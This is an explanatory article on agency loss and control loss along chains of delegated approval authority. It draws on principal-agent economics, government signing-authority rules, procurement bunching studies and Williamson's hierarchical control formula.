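# Agency loss along chains of delegated approval authority

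## What is a chain of delegated approvals, and what is lost along it?

In a chain of delegated approvals, the people at the top of an organisation let others decide on their behalf which requests to grant, and those others pass part of that power further down. Companies, ministries, universities and hospitals all depend on such chains. A head of department who approves a new hire or a month of computing time uses a power that began with a company's owners, or a country's voters, and was delegated several times before it reached her.

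Authority passes down a chain of delegated approvals, along with some idea of what the people at the top want. Requests pass up the chain with some account of why they should be approved. Information can be lost in both directions. The department head may have only a rough notion of the top's priorities, and the chief executive may have only a two-line summary of a team's reasons. How much the top's wishes still count at the bottom depends on what is passed down. Scrutiny is the effort an approver spends on finding out whether a request deserves approval, and the approver has to work with whatever information is passed up. Most of the theory concerns human approvers, but nothing in it requires them to be human, and an organisation can give the same powers to AI systems.

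### Principals, agents and agency loss

A principal hands over a task or a power, and an agent acts on the principal's behalf. In 1973 the economist Stephen Ross counted agency among the "oldest and commonest codified modes of social interaction", citing employer and employee, and the state and the governed, as examples. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gives the classic definition of agency as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service, and which involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". In sub-delegation, the agent passes part of that authority on to someone else and so becomes a principal too. A division head, for example, is the chief executive's agent and the department head's principal.

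*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) suggests why those at the top would accept this. In a large organisation, the detailed information needed for good decisions is spread across many people and levels, and it is often easier to move the decision to the information than the reverse. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification, or approval), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring how it went and setting rewards (monitoring). They hypothesise that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial results survive partly because they separate initiation and implementation from ratification and monitoring. But the knowledge needed to ratify well is scattered too, so the top also delegates ratification, and the approvers then need someone to monitor them.

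The loss to those at the top of the chain is called agency loss, and the political scientist Kaare Strøm offers a usable test for it. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, compares what the agent did with what the principal would have done with the same information. Suppose a chief executive has told every department to hold computing costs flat, and a department head breaks the rule because she has learned that a product will fail without one more round of testing. If the chief executive would have paid for the testing knowing what she knew, she has disobeyed but there is no agency loss. Had she followed the rule and refused the testing, there would have been agency loss even though she obeyed. If both would have made the same mistake, the bad result is not agency loss. The test's weakness is that almost nobody observes what the principal would have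 done, so outside an experiment it has to be inferred.

Jensen and Meckling use the broader concept of agency costs, which are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour (bonding), and the "residual loss" from decisions that still diverge from the principal's interest. Agency loss is similar to the residual loss, while an approval step counts as monitoring because it takes up people's time. Adding a level of approval can therefore reduce the loss and still leave the organisation worse off, and a sensible principal will tolerate some loss because removing the last of it would cost more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling confined their analysis to owners and top managers, but they noted in a footnote that agency costs arise at every level. For example, a chief executive cannot perfectly control the divisional vice-presidents, who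 can use some of the firm's resources for their own ends. They thought these lower links were harder to analyse because the rights and duties of the people in them vary more and are seldom written out in contracts.

An agent can cause a loss by omission, leaving undone something the principal would have done, or by commission, doing something the principal would not have done. Adam Smith, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling quote at the head of their paper, expected both "negligence", an omission, and "profusion", a commission, from directors who manage other people's money. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists the modern equivalents, which are low effort, an omission, and self-dealing, perquisites and excessive growth, all commissions. A department head who leaves a request unread commits an omission, while one who approves a doubtful project because it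 makes her department bigger errs by commission. Both can end in a false approval, which is approval of a request that the ultimate principal, fully informed, would have refused. The two false approvals look identical in the records but need different remedies, because more time to read would help only the department head who had not read the request.

Neither fault would last long if the principal could see everything. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two things that a principal may fail to see.

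With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. For example, a team knows that its job would run on half the processors it has asked for, but the department head cannot tell from the request how many the job needs. Arrow's example is the productive unit in a decentralised socialist economy, which may conceal how much it could produce because lower targets are easier to meet. He notes that firms face a similar problem when they decentralise.

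With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. For example, a department head approves a request without opening the attached plan, and the division head sees the same signature he would have seen if she had read it carefully. Arrow adds that the outcome must depend partly on chance, since otherwise the principal could infer the agent's behaviour from the result. Research easily meets this condition, because projects often fail even when approving them was not a mistake.

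Economists frequently call hidden information *adverse selection* and hidden action *moral hazard*. Both names come from insurance. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer charges everyone the same premium and the people who know they are bad risks buy the most cover. Moral hazard occurs when a fire policy makes its holder less careful with matches. Arrow thought the terms strictly fitted only special cases, but political scientists use them broadly, which helps to distinguish problems by when they arise. Adverse selection is a danger when a principal picks an agent or an approver picks among requests, while moral hazard arises afterwards, when the agent has the power and nobody is watching. A remedy for one may do little for the other. Strøm judges that parliamentary government may suit problems of adverse selection particularly well but is a less certain cure for moral hazard. Something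 similar holds for approvers, since a company can appoint only conscientious department heads and still not know which of them read the file on a busy day. Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, also political scientists, sorted the principal's defences into four groups, from careful selection to vetoes held by other agents.

### From voters to civil servants, and from owners to teams

Strøm describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of four delegations. Voters delegate to elected representatives, who delegate to a prime minister and cabinet. The prime minister delegates to the ministers who head the departments, and the ministers delegate to civil servants. The edited volume *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) follows these four stages through all 17 parliamentary democracies of Western Europe from 1945 onwards.

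Accountability runs back up the chain. Each agent answers to a principal, who can demand an account of what the agent did and reward or punish the agent for it. Civil servants answer to their minister, ministers to the prime minister, the cabinet to a parliament that can vote it out, and representatives to voters who can decline to re-elect them. Each principal deals directly only with the next link. A voter who dislikes a tax official's decision has no power over the official, and has to hope that displeasure with a member of parliament will work its way down through the cabinet and a minister. Strøm accordingly counts ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the drawbacks of parliamentary government, and he expects greater losses in longer chains.

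A large company has a similar chain with an extra link or two, running from owners to board, chief executive, division, department and team. The top links are often written down. In BHP's *Board Governance Document* (2023), the mining company's board describes its role as representing the shareholders, and refers both to matters it reserves for its own decision and to the authority it delegates to the chief executive. Accountability runs back up the chain. According to BHP's *Annual Report 2020*, the chief executive is accountable to the board for that delegated authority. Fama and Jensen describe a general pattern in which shareholders usually keep a vote on a few matters, such as board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new stock issues. The board delegates most other decisions and much of the checking to people inside the firm, but keeps the right to ratify major policies and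 to hire, fire and pay the top managers.

The analogy is limited because voters can't sell their stake as shareholders can, and they have no close equivalent to the share price or the threat of a takeover, which Fama and Jensen treat as outside checks on managers. These checks apply to the firm as a whole, and a share price hardly reflects whether a department head was right to approve one team's request. Below the chief executive, the firm therefore depends mostly on its own hierarchy, in which higher levels ratify and monitor what lower levels propose, and on what colleagues notice about each other.

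### Approval limits and serial approval

People speak loosely of a request "going up the chain", and the phrase covers two quite different arrangements.

An approval limit is the largest commitment a post may approve without going higher. Where a firm relies on approval limits, a request goes to one post senior enough to decide it, and the levels above that post never see it. Under serial approval, several levels must each approve the same request, and in the purest version every level signs. Business software offers versions of both. For Dynamics NAV 2016, an accounting and management program, Microsoft published an example with three people. User 1 may approve purchases up to €100, User 2 up to €500, and User 3 without limit. User 1 submits a purchase, and who gets to see it depends on a single setting:

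| Purchase by User 1 | "First Qualified Approver" | "Approver Chain" | "Direct Approver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | automatic approval | automatic approval | User 2 |
| €300 | User 2 | User 2 | User 2 |
| €2,000 | User 3 only | User 2 and User 3 | User 2 only |

"First Qualified Approver" relies purely on approval limits. "Approver Chain" also uses the limits to determine how far up a request must go, but sends it to every approver on the way. Microsoft's *How to* guide for setting up approvers describes this serial approval, in which a request does not count as approved until several approvers in the chain have approved it. Under "Direct Approver", the limits do not affect who receives a request, so User 2 receives the €2,000 purchase despite a €500 limit.

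Scrutiny can weaken under either arrangement. With approval limits, only one person reviews each purchase. User 2 reviews the €300 purchase, and User 3 never learns whether User 2 looked closely. User 3 reviews the €2,000 purchase without hearing from User 2, who is more likely to know whether User 1 needs the item. Serial approval adds reviewers, but each may look less closely because they are relying on the other. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question.

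Under either system, a request can also pass without any scrutiny. Microsoft's *Set Up Approval Users*, a guide to the related program Business Central, warns against making the same person both requester and approver in one approval group, because the software then always approves that person's requests automatically. This setup removes Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing from ratifying.

### A team asks for computing capacity

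Suppose a research team at a company that develops AI models wants extra processors for three months, at an internal price of $400,000. There are four possible approvers above the team. The head of its department may approve up to $100,000, the head of its division up to $1 million and the chief executive up to $10 million, and anything larger goes to the board. With approval limits alone, the division head decides. In a hybrid like "Approver Chain", the department head and the division head both sign. Under full serial approval all four sign, although few real boards would want to see a request this small.

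Computing power is scarce in practice, although the figures above are invented. TechSpot's *Tech hiring evolves as candidates ask for AI compute alongside pay and perks* reported that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic treat its allocation almost like budget approval. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* recounts that Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher at Google, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Some organisations allocate computing power partly by formula. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how that research institute shares out its processors through time budgets and a fair-share rule.

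Agency loss is hard to establish from outside an organization. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, noticed that the company's Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He discussed the idea with colleagues, concluded that he would never get enough computing power to work on the problem, and left. The article also includes Google's statement that a "rigorous, ongoing process" directs its computing resources to the most important priorities. Both accounts can be true. If Google's leaders would have funded the work had they known what Dai knew, the company suffered a loss by omission, and by this account it happened before any approver had to refuse anything. If they would still have used their processors for other work on Gemini or for paying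 customers, there was no agency loss. The published facts do not establish which they would have done.

False approvals are even harder to see, because an approved request leaves nobody with a grievance. Suppose twelve teams in one department of the invented company each ask for $90,000. Every request has a decent plan and falls within the department head's limit, so she approves all twelve. She has now committed $1.08 million, more than the division head could approve in a single signature, and nobody above her has seen any of the requests. Five departments that do the same commit $5.4 million. An approval limit restricts only the size of each commitment. A budget would cap the total, but department heads have to ask for budgets too, and those requests go up the same chain. It may even be impossible to identify which approval was false, because the chief executive might gladly have granted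 any one of the sixty requests on its own and still have refused to spend $5.4 million on all of them.

Serial approval can lead to excess spending even on a single request. Suppose the team that asked for $400,000 needs only $250,000. The department head signs because the research plan is sound. The division head signs because the department head vouches for it and the amount is in the usual range. The chief executive signs because the project fits the strategy, and the board signs because management recommends it. Each of them could defend the signature, but none has asked how many processors the job requires. Every approval along a chain can therefore look reasonable to the person who gives it, even when the total is more than those at the top would have granted if they had seen the whole.

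## How do firms and governments set out who may approve what?

A signing-authority matrix is a table stating which post may approve which kind of commitment, and up to what amount. A small one for an invented company might look like this:

| Post | Purchases within budget | Purchases outside budget | New staff | Settling legal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit head | $5,000 | none | none | none |
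| Department head | $50,000 | none | replacements only | none |
| Division head | $1 million | $100,000 | any post in the staffing plan | $50,000 |
| Chief executive | $10 million | $1 million | any post | $1 million |

Approval limits depend on both the post and the kind of commitment, and some are not sums of money. A department head, for example, can buy $30,000 of equipment if her budget covers it; otherwise the purchase goes to the division head. She can replace an engineer who leaves but cannot hire an additional one. Anything above the chief executive's limits goes to the board.

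### Posts, categories and amounts

Government matrices are much bigger. The chart in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Financial Authorities* has more than 25 numbered columns, and it splits authority over a single purchase into several powers. One official may decide that an office needs laptops, another may set the money aside and sign the contract, a third may certify that the laptops arrived at the agreed price, and a fourth may release the payment. The Department of National Defence's *Control of Financial Signing Authorities* (2023) applies the Canadian government's general rules to the armed forces. Under it, the person who certifies a transaction may not also sign the contract or make the payment, so an official who wanted to pay an invented supplier would normally need at least one accomplice. The department allows limited exceptions when the sum and the risk are low.

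The powers in these charts belong to posts. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Delegation of Authorities* has a table assigning positions, "not individuals", to levels of authority, so that the chart still applies when staff change. A large department has too many posts to list one by one, so the defence department defines generic titles and matches real posts to them. Before signing, the holder of a post also needs training and a personal form, certified in most cases by an immediate superior, who can add restrictions on amounts, types of transaction or locations. American contracting officers are appointed individually, and each receives a written certificate, usually called a warrant, that states any limits on what that officer may sign.

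Universities have their own versions, such as the University of Cambridge's *Appendix B*, a template form for delegated authority that departments can use as it is or adapt.

In the United Kingdom, all central government spending formally needs the Treasury's consent. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) explains that the Treasury sends each department a delegation letter giving that consent in advance for spending below certain thresholds. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) lists the main limits as of November 2025. The Ministry of Defence could commit up to £800 million of day-to-day spending or £1 billion of investment without seeking further consent, while the Department for Education had to seek it above £30 million and the Treasury's own limit was £15 million. The Treasury planned to base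 later limits on a percentage of each department's budget, adjusted for its financial record and the quality of the data it shares.

Some kinds of spending have much lower limits. HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance*, as updated in August 2026, lets departments pay only £500 as a one-off apology for distress or minor inconvenience. For other payments, the Treasury has replaced a special limit with conditions. A department may settle an individual compensation claim within its ordinary limits if, among other things, its lawyers put its chance of successfully contesting liability below 50% and the payment is no more than a court would most likely award. The department therefore decides each claim by a standard the Treasury has set, and its lawyers become part of the approval.

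### May a delegate delegate?

An old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, holds that a delegate may not delegate. A principal who chose an agent for her judgement has not agreed to be bound by the judgement of someone the agent chooses. But if courts applied the maxim without exceptions, approval authority could never pass beyond the first delegate.

The clearest exception is permission from the original principal. The Government of the Northwest Territories' *Delegation and Designation of Financial Authorities* (2016), for example, lets a minister or deputy minister delegate the power to make contracts to a public officer, who may pass it on only if the original delegation allows it. Courts have also inferred permission from trade custom or from an emergency that the principal did not foresee. An agent can normally leave clerical work, such as typing out a decision, to others because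 it does not involve making the decision.

Ministers also rely on the *Carltona* doctrine, named after the English case *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could not personally take the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to them. A civil servant's decision therefore counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The law does not treat this as delegation, but the official and the minister still have different information and perhaps different aims, so agency loss can arise between them as it would after a formal delegation.

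Canada's defence department follows the maxim. Its minister and deputy minister delegate powers directly to each post in the matrix, and the holders of those posts cannot authorise subordinates to use them. The formal chain is therefore very short, even for an officer with many ranks above him, but the ranks in between still matter because they certify the forms and choose the restrictions. Some clerks also sign on behalf of a manager who remains accountable for the transactions, which is close to the *Carltona* idea. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada has a longer formal chain. According to its *Supporting Notes*, the minister delegates to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who delegates in turn.

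British practice encourages sub-delegation. HM Treasury wants authority to be held wherever decisions can be made most efficiently. It lets each department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending, decide how far down to delegate. Departments also set limits for the semi-independent public bodies they sponsor. These limits should generally be no higher than the department's own.

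That condition is an example of attenuation, the rule that each act of delegation may narrow the power passed on but never widen it. The British rule is slightly looser than pure attenuation, because the Treasury can agree to a higher limit for a public body in exceptional circumstances. The Canadian defence department allows no such exception for its clerks, whose powers may not exceed those on their manager's own form.

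In *Annex D*, for example, Brittain (2026), the finance chief of England's health department, set out the powers of the NHS Counter Fraud Authority, which the department oversees. The body has no powers beyond those listed, and the department may add its own controls to the Treasury's. A request to spend beyond these powers needs serial approval. The body's own leadership must approve it before the department does, and in most cases a minister must also sign it before the Treasury considers it.

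Attenuation keeps powers from growing as they pass down the chain, but it doesn't preserve the reasons for granting them. A manager may know that her approval limit is $50,000 without knowing what her superiors hoped she would spend the money on.

### One's own requests, split purchases and absent managers

An approval limit is easy to evade if people can approve their own requests, so most systems forbid self-approval, though the scope of the ban varies. The Government of Prince Edward Island's *Delegation of Signing Authority* (2024) requires two officials for every transaction, one to prepare the document and one to authorise it. With some exceptions, nobody below a minister or deputy head should sign where they are the payee. The Canadian defence department has a broader rule, which bars anyone from using a delegated power on a transaction that may benefit them personally. Neither rule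 would clearly stop a manager from approving a doubtful project in order to enlarge her department.

The other simple way to evade an approval limit is to split the purchase. A manager with a $50,000 limit who wants a $90,000 machine could order it as two parts at $45,000 each. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has long forbidden officials to break up a requirement merely to stay under the threshold for simpler purchasing procedures. It is hard to tell whether that was the only motive, because there are often honest reasons to buy things separately.

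HM Treasury approaches the same problem by requiring departments to compare the limit with a project's whole-life cost, including tax. If a contract lets the department order more later, the contract's upper limit counts. If costs rise past the department's limit after a project has begun, the department must seek consent for the whole project, including what it has already spent. These rules leave less room for a low first estimate, but somebody still has to decide where one project ends and the next begins.

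A department that spends without the necessary Treasury consent can ask for it afterwards. The Treasury may agree if it would have approved a timely request and if the department is taking steps to prevent a repeat. The first condition is very close to Strøm's test, and it lets the Treasury excuse spending that broke the rules but caused no agency loss. Where a statute requires Treasury consent, later approval cannot make the spending lawful.

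When a manager is ill or on holiday, an organisation must either stop work or let someone else sign. The Department of National Defence issues a separate form for acting managers. The form either states the dates of the cover or requires the manager or the certifying superior to activate each period in writing. The stand-in can use the powers only while the usual manager is away. Someone who acts for less than four months can skip the main training course if they have passed a more basic one. Stand-ins can also certify forms for subordinates, which the returning manager must review within 90 days. The limit on each signature stays the same during temporary cover, but the person signing may have less training and know less about the work.

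### How $9.6 million can pass below everyone's limit

Suppose the invented company has four departments with five units each. Every unit asks its department head for $40,000 once a month. Each request is within budget and below the $50,000 limit, so the department head can approve it.

One unit receives $480,000 over the year. Each department head approves 60 requests worth $2.4 million in total, and the four department heads together approve 240 requests worth $9.6 million. As with the sixty computing requests in the earlier example, no one above department level has approved any of these requests, although nobody has broken a rule or been careless.

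The ban on splitting helps only if the requests belong together. If a unit's twelve requests pay for the same computing service month by month, they would count as one commitment of $480,000 under a whole-life rule and go to the division head. If they pay for twelve different things, each remains a $40,000 purchase. Twenty units might still be buying much the same thing from the same supplier, and the company would get a worse price than if one person had bought for all of them. When a matrix applies to each request separately, it makes no one responsible for noticing this overlap.

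Budgets partly close this gap. A division head who gives each department $2.4 million has accepted the total before the year begins, and a budget can be divided so that the parts never add up to more than the whole. But the division head has approved an amount of money rather than a list of purchases. HM Treasury warns departments that having money in an agreed budget does not count as approval to spend it, so a project above the limit needs both money in the budget and separate approval. Below the limit, the department has the Treasury's consent in advance, and setting the budget may be the last time anyone above the department considers the spending, unless they later examine a sample of cases.

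Under a cumulative limit, each department head might be allowed to approve up to $50,000 at a time and no more than $1 million in a year. A department head who receives five $40,000 requests a month reaches the annual limit with the 25th request, at the end of May. The year's other 35 requests go to a division head. Across the company, 140 requests worth $5.6 million now go to someone more senior.

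This improves what senior managers see, but which requests they see depends on the time of year. A department head who understood the arrangement could approve her doubtful projects in the spring and leave the ones that nobody could refuse for the summer. A company could avoid this by asking for the whole year's plan in January, but that plan would be very like a budget, and department heads would have to guess what they will need in November.

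Public bodies sometimes use cumulative limits to avoid reviewing individual cases. The Office for Value for Money describes plans to let organisations agree with the Treasury on a total number of senior roles, or a total budget for senior pay, and then fill the roles without further approval. The Treasury would keep control of the total and give up its say over each appointment.

Approval limits based only on amount also fail to catch small decisions with large consequences. The Treasury therefore never delegates authority over spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", whatever the sum. Spending is repercussive if it sets a precedent or creates pressure elsewhere in the public sector. An unusual employment benefit for ten people, for example, might cost very little itself but lead staff in every other department to ask for the same. Whether spending is novel depends on the department,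 so buying military equipment would be novel for the Department for Transport but not for the Ministry of Defence.

The weakness is that the spending department has to recognise such a case before it can refer it. HM Treasury acknowledges that its central position may make it better at spotting repercussions, and it encourages departments to ask when in doubt, but a department with no doubts will not ask even when it should. This reverses Arrow's hidden information problem, since the principal may have the crucial knowledge and the agent may not realise that it matters.

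Finally, a correct signature is little evidence that the purchase was a good idea. In Prince Edward Island, the official who signs attests that the transaction fits the account, that the amount is correct, that enough money is available and that the payee is entitled to it. A properly invoiced purchase of a useless machine would meet all four conditions. The HM Treasury guidance on losses requires somewhat more, because the record must include the approver's name and grade and the basis for the decision. That makes it easier to question the approver later, though an approver may write down a reason without having examined the case closely.

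### Requests that gather just below a threshold

If people arrange requests to avoid scrutiny, the sizes of those requests should show signs of it. Without manipulation, the number of contracts should fall gradually as their size increases. An excess of contracts just under an approval threshold and a shortage just above it suggest that officials are choosing amounts with the threshold in mind. Economists call this pattern bunching.

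Most of the evidence comes from public procurement, where contract-value thresholds usually determine how openly an official must seek bids. These thresholds are not quite the same as approval limits, but they similarly tempt officials to make a contract slightly smaller to gain more freedom.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts clustered just below the new thresholds. Those contracts were roughly three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, examined a Hungarian reform that removed the duty to hold open auctions below a threshold. He also found that contracts clustered just below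 the threshold, and concluded that the added discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors.

But bunching is not always harmful. An official who trims a $52,000 order to $49,000 to avoid a month of paperwork may have saved the public $3,000. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2021) also found bunching in US federal purchases. He studied the effect of the extra rules by looking at what happened when the government raised a threshold from $100,000 to $150,000, and concluded that at those levels the rules prevented only modest waste compared with the cost of complying with them. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018) compared Italian public works on either side of a €300,000 threshold. Officials with more discretion chose the same firms more often, but the works turned out no worse and possibly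 better.

The Czech and Hungarian results are evidence against setting high thresholds everywhere, and the American and Italian results are evidence against setting low ones everywhere. The results may differ because discretion is worth more where officials are more honest or more closely watched by others, although four studies of different rules in different countries cannot establish that. They do show that a threshold affects what people request as well as who reviews it. An organisation that counts only the requests above its limit will therefore underestimate how many people wanted to spend more than the limit.

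British experience suggests that a low limit can delay decisions and take up a senior minister's time. According to the Office for Value for Money, the housing and local government ministry had a £10 million limit on day-to-day spending in 2023–24, which put 94% of its activity under Treasury approval and often added six weeks or more to the process. The Office found no evidence that the extra control added value. It also estimated that the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, had to consider about 200 approvals in a year for sums below £1 million each.

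It reports that the Cabinet Office, a central department that controlled spending on temporary workers paid more than £1,000 a day, received 246 requests for such spending in 2024 and approved them all, though it asked for more information about some. The Office for Value for Money took this as a sign that departments were making these decisions well. It could equally mean that the Cabinet Office was not checking requests carefully, or that departments did not send requests they expected it to refuse. The Office was arguing for fewer controls when it chose the first explanation.

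The government has since acted on that case. HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), an April letter to accounting officers, announced higher limits for most departments and fewer individual requests for the Treasury to decide. In exchange, the Treasury will take more part in departments' internal committees and look more closely at their management information, which is meant to show it more of how departments decide requests.

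## How much control is lost as levels are added?

An approval limit can reach every level intact, but its purpose may change each time one manager explains it to the next. Suppose the chief executive of the invented company tells the division heads to spend computing time mainly on work that could reach customers within a year, but to protect a few long shots. A division head passes this on as "put product work first". The department head, who has more product work than her processors can handle, tells her units that research requests will have to wait. Nobody has disobeyed, and each version fairly summarized the one before, but by the following spring the units have stopped asking and the long shots have ended.

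Control loss is the share of a superior's intent that subordinates do not carry out after it passes through one or more levels. The best-known method for calculating it is nearly sixty years old and requires only one number.

### Williamson's formula

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction *a*, between 0 and 1, of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A hierarchy with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links. If *a* is the same at every link, the fraction of the top level's intentions that the bottom level satisfies is *a*ⁿ⁻¹.

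The invented company has five levels (board, chief executive, division, department and unit), with four links between them. Even if each manager carries out 90% of what the level above intended, the units carry out only about 66% of what the board intended.

| Levels | Links | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 4 | 81% | 66% | 41% |
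| 7 | 6 | 74% | 53% | 26% |
| 11 | 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

One can argue for multiplying the shares of instructions that get through at each level, because an instruction garbled at one level is unlikely to be corrected at the next. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) give the example of a top manager who gets 90% of her instructions through to a middle manager, who gets 95% of those through to the workers. The workers then receive 85.5% of the original instructions.

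In Williamson's account, extra levels degrade both the orders going down and the data coming up, and worse data lead to worse orders. His *a* combines the two effects, so a chief executive cannot tell from a low value which one to fix. Williamson also thought that some control would be lost even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, and more if they did not.

Control loss is therefore not quite the same as agency loss. The department head in the earlier example caused no agency loss, because the chief executive would have wanted her to break the cost rule. She caused control loss only if "intentions" means the rule rather than the purpose behind it. On that reading, *a* falls whenever a subordinate sensibly makes an exception.

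The formula limits the size of a firm because each new level multiplies the workforce by the number of people a manager supervises, but multiplies useful output by only *a* times that number. Wages therefore grow faster than sales, and eventually adding another level loses money. In one example, each manager supervises ten people, pay rises by half with each step up, and a production worker's wage is half of what the worker's output would earn, after other costs, if control were perfect. At *a* = 0.8, the most profitable firm has three levels and 100 production workers. At 0.9, it has five levels and 10,000 workers. At 0.95, it has eleven levels and ten billion workers, more than the world's population. Whether control loss limits firms in practice therefore depends on small differences in *a*, which is very hard to measure.

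A firm can also remove levels by giving each manager more people to supervise. With ten subordinates per manager, a firm of 100 workers needs three levels, while with five it needs four. But managers with fewer subordinates can spend more time with each, which may raise *a*. If *a* is 0.85 in the flatter firm, 72% of the top manager's intent reaches the workers. The taller firm does as well if closer supervision raises *a* to about 0.9.

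### Retelling, whispering and self-interest

Williamson based the idea of cumulative loss on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, published in 1920 and 1932. Bartlett had people pass stories and arguments along a line, each person retelling the version they had received. Names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed. In a similar exercise with drawings, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a 2014 review of such experiments that found the same pattern in almost all of them, with more errors in longer chains.

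The owl drawing fits the formula only loosely, because a falling percentage suggests a picture that gets fainter, while the last person in the line drew a clear picture of a different animal. An order can likewise reach the bottom as a clear, sensible instruction that nobody at the top gave. Nobody who receives it has reason to question it, and Bartlett found that people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Unlike his participants, managers can write an instruction down and ask what it means, so his experiments are better evidence that errors accumulate than of how fast they do so in a firm.

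The economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, called the same process "whispering down the lane". In a passage that Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote in an essay for Econlib, he expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Under Williamson's formula, however, the surviving share shrinks exponentially, while the loss grows more slowly with each link because there is less left to lose. Tullock's point about complexity implies that one organisation can have many values of *a*, since a spending limit is a much simpler message than "protect a few long shots".

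Downs (1964) added a motive in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, arguing that officials interpret orders to benefit themselves, their section or a policy they care about as they work out what the orders mean for their own subordinates. He thought that in a hierarchy with many levels, the behaviour of low-level officials might end up unrelated to the goals of those at the top. He later formulated a law of diminishing control, under which control from the top weakens as an organisation grows. The 1964 paper presents its claims as hypotheses, without data.

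Downs also sorted officials by what they want, which helps predict how they will distort an order. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, "conservers" want security and convenience, and "advocates" fight for their own organisation or their part of it. If told to fund only promising projects, a climber or an advocate will probably judge many of her own department's projects promising, while a conserver may approve very few from any department.

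### Chains and grids

Strøm also expected greater losses in longer chains, and argued that a single chain of political delegation is only as strong as its weakest link. By the formula, the chain is slightly weaker than that, because the other links also lose some of the top's intent. If three links each preserve 95% of that intent and one preserves 50%, the chain preserves 43%.

Repairing the weakest link still raises the total most. Raising the bad link from 50% to 75% would bring the total from 43% to 64%, while making one of the good links perfect would bring it only to 45%. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* describes simulations of Williamson's model with between 3 and 11 levels and concludes that an organisation needs uniformly high control where people's tasks depend on one another.

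Strøm also recognized that a later agent may, by luck, offset an earlier one's deviation. Suppose voters elect a government to enforce a pollution rule strictly. The minister, who has friends in the industry, issues lenient guidance, but the inspectors dislike polluters and enforce the rule more strictly than the guidance requires. The voters get roughly what they wanted, although both the minister and the inspectors departed from their instructions. This cannot happen under Williamson's formula, in which each added link can only reduce control.

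In a parliamentary system, each agent ideally answers to one principal. Strøm contrasts this single chain with presidential systems, where delegation looks more like a grid. American voters elect the president, their representative and their senators separately. A federal agency answers both to the president and to Congress, which writes the agency's laws and budget. If the president neglects the agency, a congressional committee may still notice what it is doing.

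The grid also has drawbacks. The president and Congress may want different things, which lets an agency play one against the other, and voters may find it hard to tell whom to blame. A company creates a small grid when it makes a department head answer to both a division head and a finance director. The second superior may notice what the first has missed, but each may also check less because the other is checking.

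### Must the losses compound?

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors need not accumulate as levels are added. In their model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe it, effective monitoring can counteract errors as a message moves down, and an organisation can grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful to the original than the original itself.

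Their objection works if each manager hears only from the level above, but many managers have other sources. A department head who has read the board's written policy can correct the division head's account of it, and an auditor can compare the two. Downs thought that people at the top need duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels, even though these look wasteful, to find out how much the official channel distorts information.

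Marris and Mueller also thought that errors grow linearly with the length of the chain. With a 2% loss at each link, this assumption makes little difference over ten links, which lose 20% if the losses add up and 18% if they compound.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, studied effort instead of messages. They found that loss of control depends on whether employees know when they are being watched. If they know, they can slack off the rest of the time. A supervisor who slacks off watches her own subordinates less, so slackness can spread down the hierarchy and limit the size of the firm. If employees cannot tell when a check is coming, the risk of a penalty can make steady work worthwhile at every level, and the number of levels does not limit the firm's size. Tullock had already suggested that supervisors review work at random and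 without warning.

Camacho and White (1981) replied to this argument in *A Note on Loss of Control*. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who defend Williamson, regard the reply as a mathematical refutation and say that only "brave additional assumptions" could save the original claim.

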